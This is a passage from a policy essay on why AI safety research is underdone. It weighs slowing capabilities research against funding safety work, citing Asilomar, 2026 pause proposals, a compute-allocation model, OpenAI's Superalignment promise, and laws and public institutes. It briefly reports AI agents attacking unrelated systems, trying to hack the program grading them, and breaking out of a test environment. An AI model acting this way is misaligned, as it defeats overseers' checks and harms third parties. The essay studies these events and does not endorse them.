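The critics' case is strongest on whether AI safety comes from outside challengers. Coefficient Giving and Anthropic's founders aren't outside the circles of power in any useful sense, though PauseAI and university researchers who can't get data from the companies are. AI safety therefore includes some challengers but isn't itself a counterpublic.

The table gives a rough judgement on five topics.

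| Topic | Named gap | Broad benefit | Feasible | Neglect serves those in control | Outside challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of labs' safety claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How chatbots persuade and attach users | Yes | Yes | Yes, with logs | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Some |
| Control of far more capable AI | Partly | Yes, if the danger is real | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
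| Indirect rebound effects of AI | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Plausible | Yes |

The evidence suggests that some parts of AI safety are undone science and others aren't. Independent audits and research on persuasion fit the idea best. Audits are a typical concern of people who fear a catastrophe, while persuasion research is about harm to people who use chatbots now. Researchers in both areas need data that the companies hold, so the two camps have a practical reason to ask for access together, even if they never agree about eugenics or the risk of catastrophe.

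## Should the gap be closed with more safety research or less capabilities research?

In Joe Carlsmith's model, people can stop AI systems from becoming too powerful to keep safe either by doing more safety research or by slowing capabilities research. Discussions of undone science are mostly about adding research, since the term describes research that someone wants more of. But Frickel and colleagues point out that challengers also say some research deserves less attention, and that one demand can lead to the other. An animal rights group may start by opposing experiments and end up supporting more humane ones. Greenpeace's campaign against chlorine led it to call for research on substitutes.

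People will agree to more safety research more readily than to less capabilities research. Adding safety research doesn't make anyone wait longer for a cure or a better product, require companies to trust their rivals, or give governments reason to worry about falling behind China. Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, so doubling that share would leave most of the company's capabilities work untouched.

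More funding can't easily speed up safety research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones and others for a model worth studying. Models of AI races also suggest that labs may respond to better safety methods by developing capabilities faster. People who want to slow capabilities research usually want more safety research too, with the slowdown giving safety researchers time to catch up.

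### A pause in genetic engineering

Biologists tried something similar in the 1970s, soon after they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Frickel and colleagues cite the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, as a case of scientists calling for a moratorium to pre-empt government rules. The pause had begun the previous July, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

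The meeting mostly ended the pause. About 140 people, most of them scientists, agreed that the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that a few kinds of experiment should still wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded.

Scientists seem to have respected the pause and used the following years to study the risks. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues bred a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice to see whether the animals became infected. The results suggested the danger was smaller than many had feared, and around the end of the decade the NIH relaxed its rules.

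The pause didn't stop genetic engineering as a whole, because the letter covered only certain experiments. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and companies began selling it in 1982. The NIH's rules didn't bind companies that used their own money. The scientists' restraint also didn't stop the Soviet Union, which was then expanding a secret biological weapons programme and later used genetic engineering in it.

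Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short, narrow pause with a clear purpose, but a weaker one for slowing AI. The biologists worked mostly on public grants, had little money at stake, and could list the experiments that worried them. AI companies have invested billions of dollars, and almost any improvement in a general-purpose model could add to the danger.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses, had proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor reports that the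 plan involves a temporary pause that the United States and China would agree on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, argued in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development would allow time to solve alignment.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out what the United States could do alone. The government could pause frontier development by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. It could reserve most compute for customers and safety research, leaving perhaps 5% for capabilities. It could also stop companies from using any model less than about nine months old to help with AI research.

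The group prefers a limit on risk, with outside assessors judging how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. Its example limit is about a 1% chance per month for each company. The group admits that this is enormous, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But a risk limit would let companies move quickly when they could show that doing so was safe, whereas a fixed limit on compute would cause most of its delay early on, while systems are still relatively weak and extra time is worth less.

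If only American companies slowed down, China might take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. It also says American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. Because the estimate of a year is a judgement about a rival's abilities, a cautious government wouldn't plan to use all of it.

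Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a milder slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

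Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejected stopping or pausing, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He called instead for a law that would, among other things, limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days and to delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

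In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie ahead before the most dangerous point. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would then add up to twelve weeks, and the waits in the proposed law to between twelve and eighteen months. Only the law could come close to the year or two that Amodei says would help. Even these totals are generous, because a company could continue its research with older models while it waited.

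Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the AI race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning. Limiting every company's pace could help the leader stay ahead. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limit.

### Who gives up the compute?

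A lab can do more safety research with its existing chips only by taking compute from capabilities research or from customers. Gan compares these two options in a model of a single lab. The model covers the period from when AI can do all of a company's software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything.

At first the lab devotes 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If it keeps these shares, the period lasts 18 months. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, so each use gets more compute even if its share stays the same.

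The pace of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of its compute. Halving its share of compute cuts the pace at any given moment to about 71% of what it would otherwise be. But the supply of compute keeps growing, so the lab finishes only about four months later.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. If *s* is safety's share of compute, knowledge grows each month by

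0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s*/5%)),

and accumulated knowledge *S* multiplies the danger by e^(−*S*). At a 5% share, a year of learning leaves about 36% of the danger that would exist without it. At a 15% share, it leaves about 25%.

Part of the risk grows each month the lab runs a model at a given ability. The rest comes with each increase in ability, however slowly the lab gets there. Cutting the capabilities share gives researchers more time to learn before each increase, but it also adds months of exposure. If nobody learned anything in the extra time, the cut would raise the total risk.

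Each additional unit of compute is also worth less to customers than the one before, so they lose less from the first units taken away than from later ones. In the main example, they give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If the lab spreads this sacrifice evenly, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts by using more than a third of its compute for safety and later returns to 5%, the risk falls to 51%. With a starting risk of 25%, this second approach lowers the risk to 14%.

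These risk figures are assumptions, not estimates of the real risk. The AI Futures Project offered 75% as an example, along with 40% as the risk under strict regulation. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. We therefore can't use the model to test whether extra time would make AI safer, because that is one of its assumptions. The model is more useful for comparing ways to pay for safety research, and the result of that comparison is the same whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%.

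Moving a percentage point of a lab's compute to safety research reduces the danger by about a quarter more if it comes from capabilities research than if it comes from customers, because it also delays the finished system and so allows more time. But the delay postpones the system's benefits too. Once the system exists, the lab no longer needs compute for capabilities research. If customers could then use more than about 64% of all the lab's compute, they would lose a lot from a delay, and it is better to take the extra safety compute from them now. Below 64%, some of it should also come from capabilities research.

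A lab should also take the compute for more safety research from capabilities research if capabilities research already uses more than 64% of the total, however much compute customers could use later. The same is true if about nine tenths of what the lab learns about safety requires no dedicated compute. If safety research is very unproductive, the lab should usually take the compute from customers instead, because the extra time isn't worth much.

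The size of the sacrifice also matters. The table shows the modelled risk of catastrophe, starting from 75%, when the lab can adjust its shares over time.

| Services that customers give up | Only customers' compute is cut | Capabilities research may be cut too, and customers can use all the compute it later frees | Capabilities research may be cut too, and customers can use none of the compute it later frees |
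|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

If a lab makes only a small sacrifice, doing the safety work early matters far more than where the compute comes from. A lab that makes a large sacrifice does much better if it also slows down, mostly near the beginning.

Gan applies the rule to Anthropic, whose accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Based on that figure, Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capabilities research. Its customers are already in effect rationed, because demand exceeds what the company can serve. But not all of the 73% is capabilities research, whose share could be below 64%. The model also leaves out how rivals would respond, except for capping the lab's delay at twelve months behind its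 original schedule.

### When safety research makes models more capable

Adding safety research may do less good if some of it also speeds up capabilities, as training from human feedback did.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem in *Safetywashing*: a safety test may mostly measure capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, including school mathematics and medical exam questions, into a single capability score that accounted for about 71% of the differences between models. Then they checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

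Two common tests of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 79% and 62% with capability, while the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. Training compute predicted the two alignment scores about equally well. A company could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test report its correlation with capability.

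These two tests score answers by whether people like them, or whether another model judges that people would, so it isn't surprising that more capable models do well. The correlations show that a rising score is poor evidence of safety work, but not that safety projects make models more capable. The models were small by today's standards, and there seems to be no similar study of 2026 models.

More recent work looks at how to support safety research without accidentally advancing capabilities. In one forecast, the AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25% of compute to safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to them directly. If a rule left only 5% for capabilities research, this spillover would double the effective effort. The group proposes making companies publish the results of this safety research and nearly all the code. A company that used the compute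 for capabilities would then use up its own resources but share the benefit with its competitors. The drawback is that companies might keep their most advanced methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant.

Gan also tests a case in which safety work moderately speeds up capabilities. With 14.5% of compute in safety, the modelled risk still falls from 75% to about 59%, so the speed-up doesn't cancel the benefit. A regulator who knew about the speed-up could reduce the risk by about five more percentage points. Customers would lose less when compute moved to safety, so the safety share could be larger.

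Some side effects are acceptable if a project does more to keep systems safe than to make them powerful. But this is hard to know in advance, and a lab has a commercial reason to be optimistic. A limit on capabilities research would reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

### Research as a reason to wait

Calls for more research can also help delay a decision. Frickel and colleagues base this argument on the chlorine dispute, in which critics of the industry believed there were too many chemicals to ever screen one by one. If the critics were right, asking for a study of one more chemical supported the failing system, because it implied that such studies would eventually settle the matter and let companies keep selling their products in the meantime.

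AI companies release new models every few months, and each release makes some earlier safety findings out of date. METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods could confidently rule out misalignment, but the company went on to train more capable models. More evaluators might produce better reports about each model without changing what the company does next.

This argument is strongest where safety research can't be done in time. For example, a promise to study how to control systems far more capable than people is a poor reason to keep building them. The argument is weaker for work that researchers could do now, such as writing harder tests or checking how well a company monitors its agents.

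Research can also lead to action if a bad result has consequences. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests. Car makers ignored much of the research on crash injuries for years, but regulators later used it to write safety standards. Without it, Congress could still have demanded safer cars, but regulators would have known much less about what to require. Slowing capabilities research would likewise achieve little if nobody used the time for safety research.

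The AI Futures Project proposes a limit on risk, under which uncertainty would also have consequences. A company that couldn't satisfy the assessors would have to slow down until it could, much as the chlorine campaigners wanted companies to show that a chemical was safe before selling it. But the AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors. It also warns that a limit on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to do long-term safety research.

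The objection also applies to some proposals for slowing down. The employees' statement in July asked for tools to slow AI development, not for a slowdown. IFP, a think tank that examined it, recommends among other things that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Such preparation could take years. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down now with very little preparation, although its members disagree about whether slowing sharply today would do much good. If the government could act now, the lack of better tools is a poor reason to wait, because it could start with a simple rule and improve it.

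## What can make safety research get funded and done?

Slowing capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, but it doesn't pay them, give them access to a company's data or make a hard problem easier. Governments and companies have tried other ways to get the research done, from promised shares of compute to laws that require evidence of safety. How much each can help depends on why the research isn't being done. A company may have little interest in the answer, or its rivals may get most of the benefit. The work may also be difficult, or the people who want to do it may lack access to models and data.

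### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use huge amounts of compute to do far more of that research. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

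OpenAI closed the team, which then had about 25 members, in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that six people familiar with the team agreed it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. The team got its compute from the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. It published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew relays a later *New Yorker* report that the team got only 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

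Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to questions, but their account matches what Leike said publicly. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. They also said that without Sutskever nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute, so one executive's standing in the company apparently mattered more than a public promise.

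The promise was also too vague to enforce. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The announcement said many teams would contribute, so OpenAI could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the 20%.

The promise also covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company could have kept its word and still given the problem a tiny share of its total compute. Suppose the compute secured by then came to 100 units a year, and OpenAI's total supply then tripled every year. It would use 4,000 units over the four years. A fifth of the original supply would be 20 units a year, or 80 in all, which is 2% of the total. On the 5% reading, the share would be 0.5%.

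OpenAI moved much faster in 2026, after models it was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Soon afterwards, it found that it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in a new model. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced the monitoring mentioned earlier, which added 20% overhead, but only to its riskiest work. The accident seems to have led OpenAI to redirect more compute than the promise did, although monitoring isn't research.

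### A third of the budget

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike the amount OpenAI promised, this amount would grow with the budget. No frontier lab seems to have adopted the proposal. Anthropic's share in July was far below a third. According to EconoTimes, the company has discussed reserving compute for safety as one way to influence the pace of AI development.

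A compute share may also be the wrong target. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. A lab could have a third of its researchers working on safety and using only a tenth of its research compute. A company required to meet only a compute target could also run larger safety experiments than it needed, using extra compute without learning much from it.

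Critics can fairly call any such number arbitrary, but Gan offers a partial answer. Among the constant-share rules he tested, setting the safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be is only slightly worse than setting it afterward, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. In his model, at least, it's better to choose a reasonable share now than to wait until the right one is known.

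Some people would make safety's share of compute depend on how capable AI becomes. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, asks companies to give safety 25% of compute once models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. It rates GPT-6 Astra at 169. The post takes the 25% from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, which is a weak comparison because most of that money presumably buys equipment. It also assumes, very roughly, that the danger doubles every five points. On that assumption, the danger could grow almost 150-fold from GPT-6 Astra's level before the full commitment applied. The poster concedes that the demand isn't enough and mainly wants to set a precedent.

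Outsiders would still have to check whether a company had kept its promise. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could evade their basic method of logging and publishing compute use. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, auditors could enforce a 20% limit on capabilities research fairly well, but they could hardly confirm that a company had raised its safety share from 6% to 8%.

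Making a rule harder to evade can also make it less useful for safety. Westover and Sheffield would exempt narrow safety work from a limit on capabilities research, partly so that companies can spend their remaining compute on it. But they suggest dropping the exemption if officials find it too hard to judge which projects qualify. Companies could no longer avoid the limit by relabelling capabilities projects as safety work, but they would also lose a reason to move compute into safety.

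### Fixed shares in genomics and nanotechnology

Governments can reserve part of a public research budget for safety or ethics. The best-known example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of a person's DNA. In 1988 James Watson, who was about to run the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of its money would go to studying the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. Funding for these studies began in 1990 at about 3% of the NIH's genome budget, and a 1993 law raised the minimum to 5%. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, set aside about 3% of its own genome funds.

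The annual funding created a field in which philosophers, lawyers and social scientists studied genetic privacy, the use of genetic tests, and discrimination by insurers and employers. The programme had more trouble influencing policy. A congressional committee complained in 1992 that it had no good way to turn its findings into policy, and an outside review in 1996 concluded that one working group could not both guide research and advise on policy. Congress banned genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment in 2008. Researchers in the programme had worked on the problem since the early 1990s, but campaigners and some scientists also wanted the law, so it's hard to say how much the research contributed.

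Another weakness of the programme was that the people who ran the genome project also paid for the studies of its consequences. Critics doubted they would support anyone who questioned whether the project should go ahead. An AI company's safety team has a similar problem, since its budget comes from managers who want to release the next model.

The United States took a looser approach to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a few billionths of a metre. Some particles this small can enter the lungs or cells in ways that larger ones can't, so people wanted to know whether they were dangerous. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research, reported how much agencies spent on environmental, health and safety research, but Congress never set a minimum share, although some campaigners asked for 10%.

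The agencies reported $37.7 million of safety research for 2006, about 3% of a total of $1.3 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the 119 projects behind this figure. It found that 22 of them, with about 18% of the money, weren't mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect other hazards. Without those 22 projects, safety's share falls to a little over 2%. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, counted only $13 million, or 1% of the total, as highly relevant to risk.

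The share could honestly be reported as 3% instead of 1%, because research can protect people without testing whether the underlying technology is safe. A sensor that detects poison does this, as does a more reliable chatbot. The reported share rose to roughly 5% by the early 2010s, but funding wasn't the only problem. In 2008 a National Research Council committee criticised the government's safety research plan for lacking clear goals and a way to measure progress towards them.

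A ring-fenced share works best when one public agency controls most of the research money, as the NIH and the Department of Energy did for the American part of the genome project. A government could ring-fence a share of its own AI grants, but this would not affect the budgets of frontier labs, which spend their own money. A fixed share also keeps the ratio of safety funding to other AI funding constant. If a government doubles its AI budget, a 5% share pays for twice as much safety research, but the other 95% doubles too.

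### Laws that require evidence

Legislators can also make companies need safety research, as Congress did with the 1966 car safety Act. For frontier models, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to doing this. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

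A company can't meet its duties under the EU AI Act without people who know how to test models, and it can't reduce a risk that nobody knows how to measure. The duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began only a few months ago, so it's too early to tell whether the Act has led companies to do more safety research.

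American car makers had to keep the force on a crash-test dummy's chest below a set number of pounds. The AI Act has no comparable limit, mainly because nobody knows what it should be. The Act instead judges developers by the state of the art, which lets the law keep up with research but also gives companies a reason not to improve the tests. A lab that invents a much harder test for deception may soon have to run it on every model it sells in Europe. Public researchers don't have this conflict of interest, so the law would probably work better if they developed the tests.

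The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. It is debatable how far this exemption covers a model that a company uses only internally. This matters because a lab could keep its most capable model unreleased and use it to build the next one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger.

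A company needs some research to write such a summary, but the law doesn't specify how good the evidence must be. A lab could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 24 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Embarrassment is probably the more serious penalty, since journalists, employees and rivals can notice when a company breaks its published plan.

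Anthropic supported several such state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* now argues that governments need to do more than require transparency because AI is advancing so quickly. But a federal law could weaken the states' rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic is not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

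The White House has so far relied on voluntary safety commitments from companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with such commitments on 29 September 2026. Companies also made voluntary safety commitments to the previous administration. Such an accord may lead to a binding law, but until then a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation and the government's goodwill.

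### Public institutes and shared funds

Governments can fund safety research directly. The Centre for Future Generations wants them to lead in building a science of AI safety because it thinks the industry is unlikely to make this a priority. Britain has gone furthest. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs its own researchers and tests frontier models, often before their release. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have institutes, and the EU has an AI Office that also enforces the AI Act.

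The American institute works through agreements with companies. An early announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described plans to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on making their models safer. In May 2026 the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that these cover tests before and after release, as well as research on capabilities and security. Developers may also hand over models with some or all safeguards removed, which lets evaluators test for capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

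Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first. A later administration could change course again. Governments also tend to choose topics that matter for national security. That is good for research on cyberattacks and biological weapons but probably worse for research on lonely people who become attached to chatbots.

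Companies and governments can also pool their money. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. Its partners included the Canadian government, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and some researchers also get cloud computing. OpenAI later added about $7.5 million, which is 0.015% of the $50 billion it expected to spend on compute in 2026.

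Pooling addresses the problem of research that anyone can copy. In the earlier example, a $50 million safety project would save the company that paid for it only $20 million. If four companies could use the results equally well and split the cost, each would pay $12.5 million and save $20 million, so all of them should agree. But if one dropped out, the other three would pay about $16.7 million each and still save more than they paid, so every company has a reason to hope the others will pay.

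Pooling also doesn't make companies account for harm to outsiders. If the project cost $100 million, each company would have to pay $25 million to save $20 million, and all four would refuse, even though society would gain $800 million. A public contribution of $20 million or more would persuade them, and society would gain far more than it contributed.

Companies already share some safety work. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) relays a September Bloomberg report that the three had been working together for several weeks. Collaboration can keep them from duplicating experiments and help a good method spread quickly, but if each company pays for its own research, it still has the same reason to leave expensive projects to someone else.

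Funders also need to know what to pay for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents an agenda that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write, including employees of government institutes and competing AI companies. It covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, control them once they are running, and prepare society for failures. Preparing society became a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse and accidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

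Its more specific priorities include safety tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that nobody can easily train it back in. For mental health, contributors want real-world trials in which a company releases a product gradually, as in clinical drug trials. This puts neglected research on how chatbots affect their users on an agenda that companies and governments helped write, although the agenda has no budget.

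More research funding won't help much if companies don't use what researchers already know. On AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the Consensus contributors consider the science fairly mature and blame the remaining problem on poor standardisation, poor adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

### Letting outsiders in

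Outside evaluators working inside the labs could look for problems that the companies would prefer not to study. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four groups work in a secure space on the company's premises and examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, interviews with employees, disputes and publication. Anthropic plans a similar program and promises outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would check its safety practices and figures such as how it divides its compute, which would make it easier to verify a promised share.

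Companies can still limit what evaluators find by choosing who comes in, what they examine and what they may publish. METR negotiated terms that partly addressed this problem for its assessment of research speed at Anthropic. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, although they still can't judge that evidence themselves.

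Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report that participants in a discussion of the year's AI summits generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed beyond the government institutes. But a few trusted evaluators can't replace a research community. For example, a psychologist studying whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier needs conversation logs from thousands of users, preferably over many months, and a safety evaluator may never look at those logs.

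The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society, through a national regulator that checks their plans and security. Legislators could extend this right to chatbot logs, with names removed and the analysis done on a secure computer. Companies could still delay, hand over incomplete data or object on privacy grounds, sometimes with good reason, so the regulator would need enough technical staff to judge whether their objections are valid.

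A cheaper proposal is a legal safe harbour. Companies' terms of use often forbid behaviour that researchers have to imitate to test safeguards, so outsiders who run these tests may lose their accounts or be sued. In 2024 several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking companies to protect good-faith testing. A safe harbour costs a company almost nothing and helps outsiders find flaws in products that people are using now, but it doesn't give them access to logs, training data or unreleased models.

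### Which obstacle does each one remove?

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each instrument works when nobody evades it.

| Instrument | Little commercial interest | Benefits go to others | Difficult research | No outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised share of a lab's budget or compute | Partly | Only if rivals promise too | Partly | No |
| Ring-fenced share of public funds | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
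| Law that requires evidence of safety | Yes | Partly | No | Only if it mandates access |
| Public institutes and shared funds | Yes, for topics the funders choose | Yes | Partly | By agreement |
| Access for outside researchers | Partly | No | No | Yes |

None of these approaches deals with all four obstacles. A law comes closest to fixing incentives, since it binds rivals too and makes a company look for an answer regardless of profit. But if legislators demand proof that a far more capable model will stay under control, and no possible test can provide it, the company will probably submit a long document instead. Regulators would then have to accept the document or stop the release, and if they stopped it, a rule about research would become a way of slowing capabilities.

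Money helps difficult research only up to a point. Public funds and private patrons can support a group working on an unpromising problem for ten years, which a company with a product schedule seldom does. They can also pay several groups to try different approaches. But a grant doesn't supply an idea, and funders who want visible results may drift towards easier topics, as Warren Weaver did when he passed over biophysics.

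The instruments work better in combination, and the right combination depends on the topic. Independent audits of labs' safety claims are feasible, but companies have little reason to want harsh ones, so auditors need a law that gives them access and funding that doesn't come from the company under audit. Research on how chatbots persuade users and build attachment needs conversation logs and an ordinary public grant, and neither is much use without the other. Research on controlling far more capable systems mostly needs long-term funding and compute. A shared fund suits it well because every lab would benefit from a solution and none can be sure of finding one first.
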